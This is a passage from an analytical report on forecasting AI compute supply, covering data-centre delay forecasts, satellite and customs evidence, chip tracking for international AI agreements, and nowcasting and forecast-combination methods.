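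The 50% baseline is a little unfair to SynMax, since nobody knew in September 2025 that half the capacity would be late. Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, a report for the research company Sightline Climate, found that 26% of the capacity due worldwide in 2025 had slipped. Applying that rate to the list would have given about 2.9 gigawatts of expected delays instead of 5.5. A baseline that used the developer's experience would be harder to beat. The Week's *Data centers* quotes a Bloomberg columnist who says first-time developers are building almost half of the US pipeline. If predicting that all of their projects would be late worked as well as using the median date, the satellite images would have added little.

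### Problems with the test

The totals in SynMax's table don't add up. It lists 12 projects promised before the earliest date and 39 promised between the earliest and median dates, so the total promised before the median date should be 51 projects and 5.5 gigawatts. The table lists 100 projects and 7.5 gigawatts. Of the 49 unexplained projects, 24 were late, and those 24 accounted for only about 0.4 gigawatts of the extra 2. Without the 49 projects, precision would be 87% by capacity instead of 69%. Each group has the note "within 90 days", which may account for the difference, but SynMax doesn't explain how it applied this.

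The text also describes accuracy at the median date as "near 50%", as probability theory would predict, but the table gives 69%. The table's figure is more plausible, because a project has a 50% chance of missing its promised date only if that date is the median. An earlier date makes a delay more likely, so well over half of the projects in this group should be late.

The outcomes are also uncertain, because SynMax took them from reported start dates, which are usually accurate only to the quarter. At Galaxy Digital's Helios site, IIR Energy still listed a start date of 30 November 2026 after the first hall had opened in early July. A test based on that record would have counted a prediction of a long delay as correct, even though the building was already running. SynMax (2026) had expected Helios to open in early October, about three months later than it did. The site was a converted bitcoin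 mine, so there was less new construction for SynMax to detect by satellite.

SynMax sells these forecasts and chose which vintage to publish. Only its customers can repeat the test. A single vintage also covers only one set of market conditions. SynMax has been tracking projects since April 2025, so it could publish several more vintages.

### Why the total was nearly right

Although half of the listed capacity was late, about 10 gigawatts came online by June 2026, close to the 11 gigawatts on the list. Another 5.3 gigawatts came from projects that IIR Energy had not yet listed in September 2025. (Adding this to the 5.5 gigawatts that arrived on time gives 10.8 gigawatts, another small disagreement in SynMax's figures.) In general,

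capacity added = listed capacity × share on time + capacity not yet listed

An analyst who copied the list's 11-gigawatt total would have forecast at most about 10% too much. One who removed every late project but assumed the list was complete would have forecast 5.5 gigawatts, about half of what arrived. The total was close because projects missing from the list roughly offset the late ones, and there is no reason to expect that every year.

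The test covered less than 10 months, which is shorter than a typical build, so most of the unlisted capacity was probably already under construction when SynMax froze that version of the database. Forecasters can estimate how much capacity the database is missing by checking how much was missing from earlier versions.

Power plants are easier to check because the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes a monthly list of them, with official start dates. SynMax's *The Power of Precision* (2026) compares two forecasts of US power-plant capacity added in 2025:

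| | EIA, from planned dates | SynMax | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 GW | 47.2 GW | 53.7 GW |
| Texas grid (ERCOT) | 20 GW | 15 GW | 14 GW |

In Texas, where SynMax had concentrated its coverage, its forecast was much better. Nationally, the EIA's forecast was 14% too high and SynMax's was 12% too low, so allowing for delays led to an error almost as large. SynMax also made its forecast in March, shortly after the EIA published its own. The average of the two, 54.1 gigawatts, was within 1% of the outcome. That may have been luck, but averaging makes sense because the EIA's list is usually too optimistic and SynMax's method misses some projects.

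### The dispute over 2026

In early 2026, Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30–50% of the data centre capacity due that year was unlikely to open by year-end, and SynMax put about 40% of US projects more than three months behind schedule. The SynMax figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), which was based on a Financial Times report. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy said their projects were on time. In May, Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) also forecast that only 50–60% of upcoming capacity would arrive on time.

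SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival forecast, called such claims "amusing". Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June that its forecast for the end of 2026 had barely changed in six months. These claims measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SynMax | US projects due in 2026 | About 40% more than three months late |
| Sightline Climate | Capacity due worldwide in 2026, at sites above 50 MW announced since 2024 | 30–50% unlikely to open in 2026 |
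| Goldman Sachs | US capacity scheduled for the next one to two years | 40–50% not on time |
| SemiAnalysis | Six-month change in its own forecast for North America | About 1% for sites that cloud companies build themselves, under 5% for rented space |

All of these could be right. Suppose developers announce 20 gigawatts for the year. A forecaster dismisses 8 as speculative, predicts 12, and later lowers the prediction to 11.5. If 11.5 gigawatts open, more than 40% of the announced capacity is late, but the forecast has changed by only 4%.

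SemiAnalysis revised its forecast only slightly as new evidence came in, but the forecast may still have been wrong about what was built. What the percentages mean also depends on whether the forecast covers the year's additions or everything running at year-end. If 40 gigawatts are running in January and the forecast adds 20, cutting the year-end total by 5% removes 3 gigawatts, or 15% of the additions. Knuhtsen and colleagues also say they "successfully predicted" CoreWeave's 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of 2026. In June, six months before the end of the year, that figure could only match the company's own target.

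Sightline's figures are also uncertain. Its total of 16 gigawatts due in 2026 is worldwide, although some news reports, including the one by Sims, presented it as American. A US total of about 12 gigawatts has also circulated. Both totals have been reported with the same 5 gigawatts under construction, so one of the pairings is probably wrong unless almost nothing was being built abroad. SemiAnalysis objects that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts in the United States. It doesn't specify how much of that was due in 2026, so the figures may not be comparable. But Sightline's count is probably too low, because it leaves out every site announced before 2024, and a large site can take more than two years to open.

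Capacity can grow by a record amount even when a high share of projects are late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that nearly 6 gigawatts of the capacity Sightline tracks had opened in 2025. If half of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 were late, the remaining 8 would still be a third more than in 2025. Sightline expected a record year and had found only nine cancelled projects. Some later accounts did not clearly distinguish late projects from cancelled ones. The Week took a Goldman Sachs estimate to mean that only half of planned capacity "may actually come to fruition", although Goldman's May figure was for capacity arriving on time.

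Repetition has made the evidence look stronger than it is. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported an outlook from a company called Currence. Its figures of 777 projects, 16 gigawatts due in 2026 and 5 gigawatts under construction were the same as those in Sightline's February report. Identical figures can't come from an independent count, and after five months they are unlikely to be an update.

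### What had opened by late 2026

Two forecasts for 2026 are specific enough to score. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (2026) attributes a forecast of 21 gigawatts of new US capacity to SemiAnalysis and IIR Energy, and forecasts 14–16 gigawatts instead. SynMax considered 21 gigawatts too high because projects totaling about 2 gigawatts hadn't yet cleared land, and projects totaling several more would have to open before their median dates. The 6-gigawatt difference between 21 and the midpoint of SynMax's range could power about 2.1 million AI chips, assuming a facility overhead factor of 1.4 and 2 kilowatts per chip.

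SynMax has changed its explanation. It first said that the bottleneck was getting projects to the start of construction, and that those already under construction were on schedule. By September, SynMax's *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is* gave advanced packaging as the main constraint for 2026. A packaging shortage wouldn't stop builders from finishing data centres, but it would leave the buildings without chips. The new explanation therefore fits a forecast of usable compute better than a forecast of completed data centres.

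The year isn't over, and the counts published by early December don't settle the dispute. SynMax counted 10 gigawatts opening between September 2025 and June 2026, or about 1 gigawatt a month. If most of that was in the United States and the pace was steady, about 6 gigawatts opened there in the first half of 2026. Reaching 21 gigawatts for the year would take about 2.5 a month in the second half, while reaching SynMax's range of 14–16 would take 1.3 to 1.7. This favours the lower range, but the pace was probably rising, and SynMax supplied the data.

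The other counts can't be used to measure additions:

- Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) gives 65 gigawatts operating in the United States in November and 58 under construction, but no matching figure for January.
- InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026) reports 77 gigawatts of rented data-centre capacity worldwide by the third quarter, up from 51 in 2025. That total includes space that customers have leased before anyone has built it.
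- Construction Dive (2026) found that the number of operating projects in Cleanview's data rose 124% between March and August. The United States can't have more than doubled its data centres in five months, so most of the increase probably comes from wider coverage or a change in what counts as a project.

To settle the dispute, someone would need to list the US capacity that started running in 2026, using a single definition of "online". Waiting until about March 2027 would allow time for late reports. A total above 18.5 gigawatts would be closer to 21 than to SynMax's range.

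Cleanview's data also contain a newer warning that can't be scored yet. US developers started construction on 8.4 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, 28% less than in the second. The number of buildings fell by 32%, so the drop wasn't just a shortage of very large ones. In October, developers started another 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total on record, although three buildings made up over a third of it. If the third-quarter drop reduces supply, the effect should appear between late 2027 and early 2028. Recording a forecast now would make it possible to test construction starts as a signal.

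### Tests of supplier and customs data

*Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (Hur and Samtani, 2026) is the closest published test of supplier and customs data. It forecasts changes in revenue, inventory and profitability at 116 semiconductor companies, one and two quarters ahead. Its machine-learning model covers 15,186 companies and the links between them, such as who supplies whom. The model also uses monthly trade figures for 25 customs codes from the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, along with news events and natural disasters.

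Hur and Samtani used 48 quarters of data to train the model, 6 to tune it and the last 6 to test it. Its average error in predicting revenue one quarter ahead was 23.6% smaller than that of the best competing model. This is a useful gain, and a comparison with competing models is more convincing than a list of successful predictions.

This result is still only indirect evidence about compute supply. The 23.6% figure is for the whole model, so it doesn't show how much the customs data helped. It is also an average across 116 companies, and the model may do better or worse on Nvidia. The six test quarters ran from mid-2023 to the end of 2024, when AI chip sales were growing fast. A model that did well in those conditions could still fail to predict a downturn, when an early warning would be most valuable.

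A more direct test would be to check whether Taiwanese server makers' monthly sales predict Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's third fiscal quarter runs from August to October, and Taiwanese companies publish their October sales by 10 November, usually before Nvidia reports. An analyst could fit the relationship on older quarters, forecast each later quarter using only the sales figures available at the time, and compare the errors with those of a baseline forecast.

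The obvious baseline is Nvidia's own forecast, which was 7% too low for the quarter to October 2026. If a forecast based on Taiwanese sales would have been off by 10%, the sales data would have added nothing for that quarter, even if Taiwanese sales rise and fall with Nvidia's. A stricter baseline would raise Nvidia's forecast by the average amount by which the company has beaten its earlier forecasts.

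The same approach would work for Korean memory exports. The test must use the trade figures as first published, because statistics offices later revise them. The target should also be a change in growth, because almost any two series that have tripled will look closely related. Trade totals are hard to forecast, and Pantheon's forecast for Taiwan's September exports, for example, was off by 27 points.

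### Changes that physical signals can't announce

In April 2025, US licence rules stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China. Supplier data would have correctly shown that factories had been making the chip as planned, but anyone who used it to forecast that the 600,000 to 700,000 stranded chips would soon be running in China would have been wrong.

The effect on world supply was small despite the number of chips. By its listed performance, an H20 is worth about 0.15 H100e, so the stranded chips came to roughly 90,000 to 105,000 H100e. That is about 0.5% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, though the loss mattered far more to the Chinese companies waiting for the chips. Forecasters should therefore estimate the effect of export controls on each country separately from the effect on the world total.

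Candidates sometimes announce policy changes before an election. Gina Hinojosa, for instance, promised her Texas data-centre moratorium before the election, and Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) has estimated its effect. If the pause begins in January and lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027, it would delay about 3 gigawatts, or 2.5% of the 121 gigawatts that Rystad expects the United States to add from 2027 to 2030. If the pauses lasted another year, they would delay more than 10 gigawatts, and US capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 gigawatts instead of 177.

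Only 16% of the capacity that Rystad expects still needs approval, which limits the effect of a pause. Ordinary construction delays matter more, and Rystad says they already push nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past the planned year. This is hard to reconcile with SynMax's statement that projects under construction are on schedule, unless SynMax means the dates it predicted rather than the dates developers promised.

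A forecaster can estimate the probability of a political event and multiply it by the likely effect. With a 60% chance of the shorter pause, the expected delay is 1.8 gigawatts. The forecast should also show the two outcomes separately, because neither is likely to be a delay of exactly 1.8 gigawatts.

An expected rule can also distort the physical signals before it takes effect. Rystad Energy notes that some Texas developers now have a reason to apply early for stormwater permits, which would let them clear land before a new pause. Cleared land has been good evidence that a project will go ahead, but a rush of clearing in Texas around the turn of the year would be weaker evidence. Virginia could have a similar rush of power contracts in December, because contracts signed there from January will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, 30 times what ERCOT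 asked for in Texas.

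## What an outsider can verify and where each record misleads

Only SynMax's customers can check its forecasts, but outsiders can check many other signals, some much more fully than others. It helps to ask whether someone else can get the same record, whether they can repeat the reasoning from that record to an amount of compute, and how hard it would be for the company or country under observation to mislead them.

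| Record | Can someone else get it? | Can they repeat the inference? | Cost of misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Yes, free for listed companies | Only by assuming prices and a product mix | High, because false accounts can lead to prosecution |
| Customs data | Yes for national totals, often not for single shipments | Only by assuming a product mix | Moderate, because false declarations are illegal but officials open few shipments |
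| Permits | Usually in the United States, less often elsewhere | Yes for the planned equipment, but not for what the owner will build | Low for an inflated plan, higher for a false statement |
| Images | Yes, but sharp ones cost money | Yes for construction dates, but power requires a cooling model | High for large buildings and outdoor cooling, low for anything indoors |
| Chip counts | Yes for published totals, often not for the data behind them | Only if the analyst publishes the inputs | Depends on the records behind the count |
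| Telemetry | Only if the operator shares it | Only with the operator's logs | Low, unless the hardware resists tampering |

An accurate revenue figure can still be a poor guide to compute. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20 chips outside China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a newsletter that summarised the results. Auditors check Nvidia's annual accounts and review its quarterly ones, so the amount is probably reliable. At an assumed $12,000 each, $650 million buys about 54,000 H20s, or 8,000 H100e. At $37,500 each, it buys only 17,000 B200s, but they provide 43,000 H100e, about five times as much. Nvidia also released $180 million that it had set aside for losses on H20 stock, which raised its profit but not the supply of chips.

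Anyone can buy a satellite image of a data center and count the cooling fans, but two analysts who agree on the count may still reach different power estimates because they assume different fan speeds. Epoch AI publishes its method, so a critic can at least change the assumed speed and recalculate.

### When two sources are really one

Two estimates confirm each other only if they don't share the same mistakes. Suppose two analysts each tend to be off by 20%. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates tends to be off by about 14%. If both took their production figure from the same research firm, averaging doesn't help and the error is still 20%. In general,

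error of the average = error of each estimate × √((1 + correlation) ÷ 2)

where the correlation is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. At a correlation of 0.8, the average is still off by 19%, so the second estimate adds almost nothing.

Some copied figures are easy to spot. Globaia's *Datacenter Buildout*, an online dataset, lists 213,211 H20 chips at an Alibaba data centre in Zhangbei, China. The entry links to Epoch AI's page about the same data centre, so the figure is almost certainly a copy, though its precision can make it look like the result of a separate investigation.

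Estimates of Huawei's output are harder to trace. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts 2025 shipments of Huawei's Ascend AI chips at 805,000 and attributes the number only to "our data". Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* later gave about 812,000. The difference of less than 1% would support both figures if two teams had counted separately. Until someone shows that they did, it is safer to treat them as one estimate.

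ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes a better attempt to make independent estimates. One writer for the newsletter added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. A colleague estimated how much compute China's AI services need and got 2.8 million. They didn't share their numbers until both had finished.

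The agreement is still weak evidence. The second writer estimated that running and training models required about 558,000 H100e, then assumed that this was 20% of all the chips China had, with the rest in reserve, in transit or between jobs. The writer considered anything from 10% to 30% reasonable, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million H100e. The comparison could therefore have exposed only a very large error in the chip count. The writer also accepts that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

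### Huawei's Horinger campus

In the United States, Epoch AI checks its image-based estimates against permits and company statements (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). It had much less information about Horinger, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) relied mainly on commercial satellite images.

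The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared this figure with 304 megawatts for the substation and 230 megawatts for the backup generators. These checks are useful because a mistake about the cooling towers would not affect either one. But with an overhead factor of about 1.3, which Epoch AI describes as typical, 286 megawatts of IT power would need about 372 megawatts in total, more than the substation can supply if 304 megawatts is its full capacity.

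Partly empty racks could explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, which reduces the four buildings' IT power to 216 megawatts and the total to about 280. But the 76% is a reported average for the wider Horinger New Area, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier. If they were full, the campus would have about a third more compute than Epoch AI estimates.

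| Date | Building | Evidence of operation | Campus IT power | Campus compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | Moving fans | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | 4 | Moving fans, parked cars | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | 5 | Moving fans | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 2 | Completion filing, plus three months to install servers | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |

A satellite camera can record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. An image from March 2026 also shows what looks like water vapour above the first building's cooling towers. These are good signs that the cooling was running on those days, but they don't show when it started. The first building already looked finished in February 2025 and may have opened well before the June image was taken.

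China publishes some useful records. A local government announced that Building 2 had completed its "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September 2026, and Epoch AI added three months to that date to forecast the opening. The announcement helps date the building, but it can't replace a permit that lists the generators or cooling water flow, as Nebraska's did for Google's Omaha campus.

The evidence about chips is much weaker. Cottier and Bye assumed that chips start running four months after sale and that the racks held the mix of models Huawei had been selling at the time. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Because the chip mix comes from Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's sales, the result can't confirm those estimates. Cottier and Bye checked that the campus would have used a plausible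 share of all 910Cs sold by March 2026, about 11%, but many other chip counts would also give a plausible share.

The images also can't show who made the chips. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. The same power could run about 200,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, which is outside Epoch AI's interval. Nvidia chips are unlikely because Huawei's documents describe its own AI servers at the campus, but that evidence comes from Huawei itself.

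Ownership and use can be uncertain too. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100e of compute, but describes ByteDance only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips. According to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it.

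### Where the records are thin

Small sites are easy to miss. Nineteen data centres of 15 megawatts, each in an ordinary commercial building, would together have about as much power as Horinger's four AI buildings. PurePC reported that Epoch AI's map covered 13 sites and about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI. Some of the added sites were new, but Epoch AI had also widened its search, so a site's absence from an early map is poor evidence that it didn't exist then.

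Important equipment may also be indoors, as water-cooled chillers usually are, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Floor area is an even less reliable guide to compute. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, describes a cluster of 100,000 AI cards in a hall of about 2,000 square metres. Google's first building in Omaha is about 14 times larger. The newspaper credits liquid cooling for the hall's efficiency, but the cards would still produce 50 megawatts of heat, assuming each draws 500 watts. Cooling equipment outside would be a better clue than the size of the hall.

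An outsider can't check a site by satellite without knowing its location. Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese AI company Z.ai had powered up a one-gigawatt data centre, but its source did not disclose the location. Chip estimates still allow a rough check. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip, so a gigawatt would run 510,000 to 670,000 similar chips, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. That is at least a third of all the 910Bs and 910Cs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei had sold by March 2026. The site more plausibly has a gigawatt of electrical capacity but far fewer chips, especially as Tom's Hardware notes that China can build such a shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

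Customs records are vague where AI servers share a code with other computers, and re-export makes them even harder to interpret. If servers pass through a third country, as some may have passed through Malaysia, each customs office may correctly record its own part of the journey without anyone recording the whole route. This hardly affects a forecast of world supply, because the servers can run wherever they end up, but it could make an estimate for one country badly wrong.

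Sharp commercial satellite images are practical for checking known sites but too expensive for searching a large country. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million. Free images are too coarse to show most cooling equipment.

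Buyers of satellite images also depend on the companies that sell them and the governments that license those companies. The United States, for example, can order its licensed operators to limit what they collect or distribute. An image's terms of use may also prevent an analyst from sharing the original file, so a reader who wants to recount the fans may have to buy another copy. If new images of a site stop appearing, an analyst should first check whether the supplier still sells images of that area.

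### Tracking chips under an international agreement

Researchers have proposed using many of these signals to enforce international limits on AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They recommend monitoring both chips and data centres but expect tracking chips to be more reliable, because few companies can make advanced chips. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training could let developers train one model across many smaller sites.

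This would require a chain of custody, a continuous record of where each chip is and who holds it. Inspectors would establish where existing chips are from declarations and visits, and could monitor factories to record new ones. Security cameras would then help ensure that declared chips stay in their data centres. At each count, inspectors could calculate

missing chips = chips at the last count + chips made since − chips destroyed − chips found

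Public sales estimates are far too imprecise to show whether small groups of AI chips are being kept outside monitored facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning such groups if they exceed 16 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026. An error of only 5% in that estimate would be about 45,000 chips, or 34,000 H100 equivalents, which is more than 2,000 times the proposed limit. Inspectors would therefore need factories' records of individual chips.

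Satellite images couldn't be used to enforce the limit either. Sixteen H100s need about 30 kilowatts, while the Federation of American Scientists focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Scher and colleagues would therefore combine supply-chain tracking and mandatory reporting with intelligence, open-source research, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The Federation also sees satellite imagery as one of several layers of verification.

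Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if countries gave them access, and they expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Remote location checks probably need better chip security first, because anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location. One type of secure processor that monitors an AI chip could probably be designed and tested in under two years, then added to existing chips. But the vast majority of the verification methods they studied need years of research and development. They still judge that verifying many agreements is likely feasible, even soon, with substantial political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries.

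Inspectors with regular access to data centres could learn commercial or military secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, along with lost benefits from AI, costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of the US lead and possible misuse by authoritarian governments. They think their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but say the political will does not yet exist. Both proposals come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the later one argues for halting progress towards superintelligence. The proposals' ratings are informed judgements, and nobody has tested the full system.

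Monitoring could also become harder if more countries learn to make advanced chips, because each would have to let inspectors in. Huawei relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for its high-volume chips, according to SemiAnalysis, so inspectors at TSMC would miss those chips.

### Enough evidence to forecast, or to accuse

The Horinger estimate is precise enough for a forecast of world compute. Its 90% interval is 105,000 H100e wide, or about 0.3% of a world total of 40 million. If errors at different sites are unrelated, many will also cancel out when a forecaster adds the sites together.

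An inspector has to reach a conclusion about a single site. If an agreement capped each site at 100,000 H100e, the estimate of 36,000 to 141,000 for Horinger would not show whether Huawei had complied, so the inspector would have to go inside and count the chips.

Failing to find a violation is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose a country has three secret data centres and outsiders have a 44% chance of finding each one, the share of the world's AI compute on Epoch AI's map in September 2026. If the chances are independent, outsiders will miss all three about 18% of the time. The real chance of missing them all is probably higher, because a government would try to hide these sites and the 44% figure includes companies that build in the open.

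False alarms are the other danger. Suppose 10 of 1,000 data centres are breaking the rules, and a screening method flags 90% of violators but also 5% of honest sites. It would flag 9 violators and about 50 honest sites, so only 15% of the flagged sites would be violators. The method would be very useful for deciding where to send inspectors, since visiting about 60 sites would catch 9 of the 10 violators, but a flag alone would be far too weak a basis for accusing a country of breaking a treaty.

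## Combining the signals into one forecast

No single record covers both the chips and the powered space to run them, so a forecast of usable compute has to combine several records. The forecaster chooses a date and a unit, forecasts chips and powered space separately in that unit, and uses the smaller figure. The forecaster then adds a range and lists in advance what news would change the forecast.

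### Choosing the date and unit

A good forecasting question specifies a flow of new capacity, a place, a period and an event, such as how many gigawatts of AI hardware will start running in the United States between 1 January and 31 December 2027. Nobody can score a forecast that AI compute will "slow down in 2027" because it is too vague.

Gigawatts of IT power are a convenient unit because chip counts, site capacity and spending can all be converted into them. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts and provides 2.5 H100e, a gigawatt runs 500,000 chips, or 1.25 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and it uses the same figure for every chip generation because the cost per watt has hardly changed.

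A forecast's target date determines which events matter. To be running by 31 December 2027, a chip should be in packaging by early August and on sale by about the end of September. A new data centre should have its roof on by 3 August.

### Forecasting chips and powered space

For chips, the forecaster adds those already waiting to those that will arrive in time:

chips available = chips waiting at the start + chips delivered early enough to install

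Forecasters can estimate near-term deliveries from packaging figures. If we add one quarter for installation to Epoch AI's packaging lag, the chips that start running in a quarter are roughly two-thirds of those packaged two quarters earlier plus one-third of those packaged one quarter earlier. If factories package 1.5 million chips in the first quarter and 1.8 million in the second, about 1.6 million should start running in the third. Forecasts for later quarters have to rely on purchase commitments and capacity plans.

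For sites, the forecaster takes the share of listed capacity likely to open on time and adds an allowance for projects not yet listed.

Earlier versions of a site list are a better guide to how much capacity the list is missing than Epoch AI's estimate of its coverage, which was 46% in December 2026. Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing the compute at its sites with total chip sales. Dividing the capacity of known sites by coverage therefore reproduces the sales estimate, so the result isn't an independent check on the chip forecast.

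Where possible, the forecaster should estimate how much compute each large owner's chips could provide and how much its power could support, then take the smaller figure for each owner and add these up, since one company's spare power doesn't run another company's idle chips.

### Mixing monthly and quarterly data

On 15 November, a forecaster has data on Korean exports and Taiwanese sales through October, but Nvidia's accounts only through July. Economists have the same problem with gross domestic product (GDP), which comes out quarterly and late, while employment and factory output come out monthly. They call their estimates of the current quarter nowcasts.

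The simplest method is a bridge equation, described in *Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023). The forecaster first turns the monthly series into a quarterly one, filling any missing month with a simple forecast, and then uses past quarters to estimate how that series relates to the target.

Adding up the months discards their order. If a server maker's sales are 100, 100 and 130 in one quarter and 130, 100 and 100 in another, both quarters total 330, but the first ended with sales rising. Mixed-frequency regression, or MIDAS, keeps this information by giving each month its own weight:

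quarterly target = a + b × (w₀ × latest month + w₁ × month before + w₂ × month before that + …)

The weights add up to 1, and the forecaster estimates them from past data along with a and b. *The MIDAS Touch* (Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov, 2004) shows that in large samples, estimating the weights is more efficient than adding up the data first. But six months of daily data would need 132 weights, so in practice the forecaster makes them follow a curve with only a few adjustable parameters.

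A dynamic factor model can handle hundreds of series. It assumes that they move together because of a few hidden common factors, such as overall demand:

each series = its average + its sensitivity × the common factors + its own noise

target = a + b × the common factors

Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, first estimate the sensitivities from the period in which every series is complete. They then estimate the factors from all the data, including the incomplete last months, using a Kalman smoother, an algorithm that updates an estimate as data arrive. The smoother treats missing figures as infinitely noisy, so they get zero weight.

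The model was tested on about 200 US series with two common factors. During the first month of a quarter, it did worse than a forecast of constant growth. It became more accurate only after the employment report in the second month. Neither the model nor professional forecasters beat constant growth beyond the current quarter. The test was slightly too easy because it used revised data instead of the figures as first published.

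Early data can be worth more than better data that come later. In one study, a regional business survey reduced forecast error a lot because it came out early, while industrial production added almost nothing by the time it appeared. Korea's 20-day export figures could be valuable in a compute forecast for the same reason, despite their noise, and the full-month figures may then add little.

These methods need more historical data than we have for AI compute. Giannone and colleagues had 13 years of data before their first test forecast. Epoch AI's Nvidia series begins in 2022, which gives about 19 quarters, and growth slowed sharply during that time. A model with ten weights could fit those quarters well and still forecast badly. A bridge equation with one or two monthly series is a safer choice for now.

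The standard versions are also linear, so they can't represent a supply that is sometimes limited by chips and sometimes by power. If server sales fall because buyers have nowhere to plug the servers in, a linear model may predict a chip shortage. It is better to use these methods only for chip deliveries and to forecast powered space site by site.

### When a simple average will do

A simple average of several forecasts of the same quantity is hard to beat, according to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research on the subject. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equal-weight average came third for yearly series.

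In theory, more accurate forecasts should get more weight. For two forecasts with unrelated errors, the best weight is

weight on A = B's squared error ÷ (A's squared error + B's squared error)

where "error" means the typical size of the error. In practice, forecasters have to estimate these errors from short histories. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the success of simple averages to mistakes in the estimated weights. They also support ignoring correlations between errors when estimating weights, because the correlations are hard to estimate too. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that weights can become unstable when conditions change. Weights from a period when packaging limited chip output, for instance, may be wrong once memory is the limit.

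A simple average is a poor choice when one estimate is known to be much better than the other. Suppose the cooling equipment at a site implies 200 megawatts, with a typical error of 50, and the owner's chip count implies 240, with a typical error of 25. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error puts 80% of the weight on the chip count and gives 232 megawatts, with a typical error of 22. The simple average gives 220 with an error of 28, which is worse than using the chip count alone. A simple average works almost as well when the errors are similar. If they were 50 and 40, it would have an error of 32, compared with 31 for the best weights.

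If two estimates have unrelated errors, their simple average improves on the better one as long as the worse one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better one's.

### Taking the smaller of two uncertain numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a forecaster wants to know how much AI hardware will start running in one country during 2027. Chips that need 2 gigawatts of power are waiting on 1 January, and suppliers should deliver chips that need another 10 gigawatts by the end of September. Developers have listed 12 gigawatts of sites due that year. If 60% of that capacity opens on time and unlisted sites add 2.8 gigawatts, there will be powered space for 10 gigawatts of chips.

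| | Central forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 12 GW | 2.4 GW |
| Powered space | 10 GW | 2 GW |

The standard deviation measures the typical size of the error. If errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two-thirds of outcomes are within one standard deviation of the central forecast.

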